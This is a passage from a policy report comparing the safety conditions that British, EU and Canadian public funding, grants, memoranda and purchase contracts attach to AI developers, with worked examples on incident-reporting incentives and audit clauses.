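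Incident reporting, unlike testing, does not depend on a developer's enthusiasm, but the developer does need a reason to report. Suppose, using invented figures, that admitting an incident would cost a developer $50 million in lost business, and that there is a 30% chance of the incident coming out anyway. The expected cost of silence is then 30% of the combined lost business and contract penalty for concealment, so the penalty must exceed about $117 million to make disclosure cheaper. If the chance of exposure is 80%, a penalty just above $12.5 million is enough. But if the agency can withhold only the $2 million or so that the Pentagon obligated under each prototype agreement, disclosure is cheaper only when the chance of exposure is above about 96%.

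OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents although no published contract term required it, so fear of a penalty is not the only reason companies disclose them. They may have wanted to keep the public's trust, or expected the victims to trace the intrusions. A company in more financial trouble might judge differently. The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecutors would normally have to prove intent, but a developer's lawyers might still advise it to say little about an accident until they were sure.

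A law could require every developer to report incidents under the same rule, whether or not it sells to the government, with penalties that do not depend on the size of a contract. It could also direct those reports to an office that does not need the model for its own work. But Congress would have to define in advance which incidents and models the law covers, and it might do so badly or take years.

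Several bills would partly address these problems. The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish CAISI in law, making it harder for an administration to sideline, and raise its funding to $20 million. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for CAISI and have it license independent auditors. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations, including advice not to release a model. Unlike the September accord, the draft would not let them choose an auditor that the government had never examined.

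## Public funding and purchase terms in Britain, the European Union and Canada

Most of the British funding discussed here pays for AI safety research. The European Union funds research and computing time under rules that apply to every recipient. Canada has put C$240 million toward one developer's computing capacity.

Paying for safety research is different from attaching a safety requirement to other funding. A ministry pays for safety research when it funds a university study of how chatbots leak private data. If it hires a developer to build a chatbot for tax offices, it can impose a safety requirement by withholding the last instalment until the chatbot passes a leak test. A government can therefore spend heavily on safety research without requiring anything of the companies that build the models.

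### British grants for safety research

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), known until 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models and funds outside researchers. Its first grant scheme was for "systemic" safety, which means protecting hospitals, markets and infrastructure from the effects of AI rather than making the models safer. The scheme had a total budget of £8.5m (Computer Weekly, *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*), and each project could receive up to £200,000. AISI's *Grants* page lists 20 projects as under way.

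Under the AI Safety Institute's guide for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, recipients agree performance measures with a project officer at the start, report against them every quarter, attend regular meetings and write a final report. They must tell the officer immediately if spending departs from the plan by more than 5% of the year's funding. The institute can suspend the grant and withhold payment if the figures arrive late or the officer finds them unacceptable.

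These controls are fairly tight for a £200,000 grant. But quarterly reports are better at showing that a team is busy than that it is working on the right problem, and a team could meet all its measures without learning anything useful.

The planned second phase partly made up for this. The institute intended to offer larger grants and to use the first projects' results to decide what to fund. One of its main tests of success for the first phase was whether it identified promising directions for those grants. Teams hoping for a larger grant therefore had a reason to do good work that the quarterly figures would not capture. But the institute left the rules and amounts for later, and its grants page lists no second phase, so that incentive may have been weak. Deferring the details otherwise did little harm, since nobody was using a risky system in the meantime.

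The AI Security Institute's later schemes pay monthly in arrears, after recipients report on agreed milestones. The largest, the Alignment Project, funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, officials also review a final report to judge whether the team achieved everything it had agreed to.

AI developers help fund the Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute reports that £5.6 million of the project's £27 million comes from OpenAI, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back it. The institute received more than 800 applications for the first round and funded about 60. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, so a developer could favour research that improves its products over research that might embarrass it. The number of funders limits this risk, and the panel that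 assesses the final applications is independent of the experts who helped applicants write them. Publishing each funder's scores would let outsiders check for bias.

A grant binds only its recipient, so OpenAI and Anthropic do not have to act on what these researchers find. Future funding is also uncertain. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reported that a second round would open in summer 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page later said a similar programme was unlikely that year.

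### ARIA's plan for a new laboratory

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, tried to attach much stronger conditions. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to develop AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. In April 2025, ARIA announced that it would give one organisation £18 million for the machine learning work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) explains that success would produce capabilities with serious potential for misuse, so the organisation would need excellent security and a reliable process for deciding what to release, including papers, model weights and commercial licences.

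ARIA published the full requirements in June, in a second call also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025). The organisation had to be a British non-profit with a board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity. ARIA excluded companies and universities from hosting the work directly because it did not expect them to meet its standards, but either could set up an affiliated non-profit with a separate board. Applicants also had to raise at least £3.6 million from other sources, partly so that the laboratory would not depend on ARIA. They could write up to 40 pages on how they would run the organisation and up to 10 on the technical questions.

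The Pentagon put off assessing its four developers' models until after the award, but ARIA wanted the main safety arrangements settled beforehand. It set aside £1 million for up to five teams to spend three and a half months drafting their plans, and warned that it might fund nobody. ARIA could wait because it was commissioning a laboratory that did not yet exist, while the Pentagon wanted models that companies were already selling.

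No team received the £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the capabilities the laboratory was meant to develop. The project had lost much of its purpose during about six months of careful preparation. Dalrymple already thought ARIA would probably reject every applicant, and when a colleague suggested stopping the competition shortly before applications closed, he agreed. The conditions therefore never bound anyone, and nobody learned whether such a board would have resisted commercial pressure.

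The revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), reports that ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for mathematically checking software and other systems. ARIA had also hoped to build international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". It now considers timely agreement less likely and concentrates on making society more resilient.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes the current offer for teams that use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks each system. Because a computer can check the proofs, the funder doesn't have to trust the people or the AI that wrote them, and it learns more than it would from a progress report. But a proof holds only under its stated assumptions. For example, a proof that a firewall never admits unauthorised traffic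 would not cover an administrator who authorises the wrong traffic. Ammann acknowledges that people will need to examine the specifications and assumptions with particular care. The red team might also find an assumption that fails in practice.

ARIA can also stop some projects early. In its call for tooling projects worth £14.2 million, ARIA (2025) planned to decide after 12 months whether to continue each project for the rest of its 27 to 30 months.

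### Britain's memoranda with three developers

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. They extend well beyond safety testing to AI in public services, economic growth and security.

In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), Google DeepMind agrees to give the AI Security Institute (AISI) "priority technical access to its frontier models". The parties also plan joint safety research, and AISI signed a separate research memorandum covering shared data and joint publications, according to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has weaker wording, providing for cooperation on security risks that "may include"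 a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI.

The parties describe both memoranda as voluntary and not legally binding, so DSIT could not sue Google DeepMind for late access or OpenAI for sharing too little. The Google DeepMind memorandum runs for 36 months and creates no financial commitments. It also requires both sides to follow data protection law, which already applies to them. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) opens with similar language about a "shared intention" to work together.

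DSIT also agreed that taking part would neither help nor harm Google DeepMind in any competition for government work. This protects rival bidders from favouritism, but it also prevents DSIT from using the memorandum to reward good access with a contract or punish poor access by withholding one. A department that buys Gemini could still make access for AISI a term of the purchase. Officials may do this less often if they do not regard themselves as buyers, and Privacy International reports that DSIT representatives call their partnerships with suppliers "collaborations" rather than "procurement".

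### Research grants and computing time in the EU

The EU attaches ethics terms to grants from Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027. Applicants check their project against a list of ethical issues that includes AI. For example, a team building a system to help doctors choose treatments would have to consider whether the system could discriminate against some patients or influence the doctor's decision too much, and explain how it would prevent this. The standard application form has also asked applicants to show that their AI will be technically robust and able to cope with errors, in proportion to the risk.

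Experts then screen the proposals and examine the more serious cases in depth. They can add requirements to the grant agreement, such as appointing an independent ethics adviser. If the recipient breaks the ethics terms, the European Commission can reduce, suspend or end the grant.

Every applicant must answer the question about AI, whereas Bateyko and Levy found that US grant notices seldom set conditions on AI. But the experts rely heavily on applicants' own descriptions of their work, so they may miss a risk that applicants played down or never thought of.

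Computing time is a growing part of EU support. Privacy International cites seven "AI Factories" worth €10 billion and the InvestAI initiative, which is meant to mobilise €200 billion of investment. AI Factories combine supercomputers with technical help for the companies and researchers using them. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which the EU runs with participating countries, allocates time on the machines. Companies can apply for anything from a short trial to a large training run, and start-ups and small firms can get time for free.

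The EU intends these computers mainly for civil uses. Applicants have to describe their project, and successful ones report on the results. They also accept the rules of the centre that hosts the computer, and the centre can normally suspend users who break them. Each centre writes its own rules, so two companies training similar models could have different duties.

These access terms matter because most publicly supported training runs will be too small to trigger the strictest duties for AI models in EU law. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. In an invented example, a start-up that gets 50,000 chip-hours, on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, could train a model with 7.2 × 10²² calculations, less than 1% of the threshold. A model that small could still be dangerous if trained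 on, say, data about pathogens. A host centre that wanted a safety test for such a model would have to make it a condition of access.

### A European purchase clause at work

The EU also has voluntary model contractual clauses that public bodies can attach to an ordinary contract when they buy AI. Experts working with the Commission published an updated set in March 2025, with one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The clauses cover matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and audits, while the ordinary contract deals with payment and liability.

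Suppose a city buys software to rank applications for emergency housing and uses the high-risk version of the clauses. The risk management clause requires the supplier to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights before delivery, reduce them and test the result. The supplier tries the software on past applications that caseworkers had judged urgent. The software misses 4% of them overall but 12% of those machine-translated from another language. The supplier improves the translation, reports that the rate for translated applications has fallen to 4%, and delivers the software.

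Eight months later the supplier replaces the translation model. Risk management has to continue throughout the software's life, so the supplier should repeat the test. The city uses its audit rights to check, and its auditor finds that the software misses 30 of 300 urgent translated applications, or 10%.

Whether this is a breach depends on what the parties agreed. The model clause requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but gives no number, because it has to work for housing, hospitals and schools. If the city had added a limit of 5%, the result would be strong evidence of a breach, since a system that met the limit would miss 30 or more in fewer than one in 1,000 such audits. Without a limit, the supplier could argue that 10% is acceptable because a caseworker eventually reads every application. A good template therefore doesn't remove Hart and colleagues' problem of incomplete contracts,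 and the city still needs to add its own measure, limit and deadline for repairs.

### What the AI Act leaves to contracts

Once a duty is law, an agency does not have to negotiate or pay more for it, and cannot waive it to save time. The EU AI Act already requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to regulators. These duties apply whether the customer is public or private.

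The penalties also don't depend on the size of any contract. The maximum fine for these providers is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the earlier example, a developer saved $7 million by skipping safety testing. If its turnover were $10 billion, it could be fined up to $300 million, so a 2.3% chance of the full fine would be enough to deter it. But regulators may impose much less than the maximum, and they would first have to show that the missing tests breached the Act.

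Contract terms are still useful alongside the Act, which takes effect in stages. Most of its duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply in late 2026, so a city that bought housing software then needed the risk management clause to make the supplier manage risks. Once the matching legal duty applies, the clause will still let the city bring its own claim against the supplier without waiting for a regulator to act.

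Incident reporting is another reason to keep a contract term, because a developer that reports an incident to a regulator may not have told its customers. An agency that wants prompt notice should require in the contract that the developer notify it when it notifies the regulator.

The Act also exempts most research and testing done before a system goes on the market, so a Horizon Europe grant may contain the main AI-specific rules for a university project. Military and national security uses are exempt too. Privacy International objects that the armed forces and civilian services use the same models, so practices from secret military work could spread to public services. Because of this exemption, the Act would not settle a dispute between a European defence ministry and a developer over use restrictions, like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

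### Canada's support for Cohere

Cohere is a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses. In December 2024 the government announced up to C$240 million for Cohere, the first award from a C$700 million fund to attract private investment in data centres (Government of Canada, *Remarks by the Deputy Prime Minister announcing $240 million for Cohere*, 2024). The government finalised the award the following March (Government of Canada, 2025). The award pays for about a third of a C$725 million project.

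*Strategic Response Fund*, a public statement by Canada's federal industry department (ISED), describes Cohere as the anchor tenant of a new data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, in partnership with the American company CoreWeave. Cohere does not build the data centre itself, so if the government wanted security rules for the building where Cohere trains and stores its models, Cohere would have to pass them on to CoreWeave, much as an integrator passes on an agency's terms to a developer.

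The public descriptions of the award mainly cover investment and computing capacity. The federal record of the agreement, ISED's *Advancing state-of-the-art Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models with Compute Infrastructure*, lists attracting a data centre provider among the expected results. It gives an end date of April 2049, which suggests that some obligations will long outlast the first generation of chips. An unnamed official told The Logic that the government wanted Cohere to remain Canadian and had received assurances that the site would open in 2025.

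The agreement does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contains terms on security, model testing or incident reports, or requires Cohere to report regularly to ISED. ISED disclosed that it had assessed the project's effects on climate, nature and the economy. It could publish a similar statement about AI safety without revealing Cohere's commercial secrets.

ISED also buys from Cohere. CanadaBuys' *Cohere Inc. (North) for Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada* records a separate federal purchase, for the department, of North, the company's AI platform for office work. The government justified limited tendering by citing Cohere's exclusive rights. With no rival bidder, the department had less leverage to demand a safety test. But a department that both funds a developer and buys from it can ask for one in either agreement. A test of North itself fits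 the purchase contract, while the funding agreement could cover models that the department never buys.

### The terms compared

| Money | Instrument | Safety term | Evidence required | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK systemic safety grants: up to £8.5 million | Grant | Safety is the subject of the research; no duty on model developers | Quarterly measures and a final report | Suspend the grant or withhold payment |
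| UK Alignment Project: £27 million | Grant | As above | Milestone reports and a final report | Withhold the monthly payment |
| ARIA's planned laboratory: £18 million, never awarded | Grant | Non-profit board, strong security and review of releases | Detailed plan before award; milestones and quarterly reports afterwards | Refuse the award; later remedies never came into use |
| UK memoranda: no financial commitments in Google DeepMind's | Memorandum of understanding | Priority model access from Google DeepMind; possible information sharing with OpenAI | No fixed test or report in either of those two | None in law for those two |
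| Horizon Europe: varies by project | Grant | Ethics terms and technically robust AI | Self-assessment, expert screening and later checks | Reduce, suspend or end the grant |
| EU supercomputers: computing time | Access agreement | Mainly civil use, plus the host centre's rules | Project description and report on results | Normally, suspension of access |
| EU purchases under the model clauses: contract price | Procurement contract | Risk management, human oversight and other duties | Tests, documents and audits | Repairs, plus whatever the main contract provides |
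| Canada's support for Cohere: up to C$240 million | Contribution agreement | Agreement apparently unpublished | Agreement apparently unpublished | Agreement apparently unpublished |
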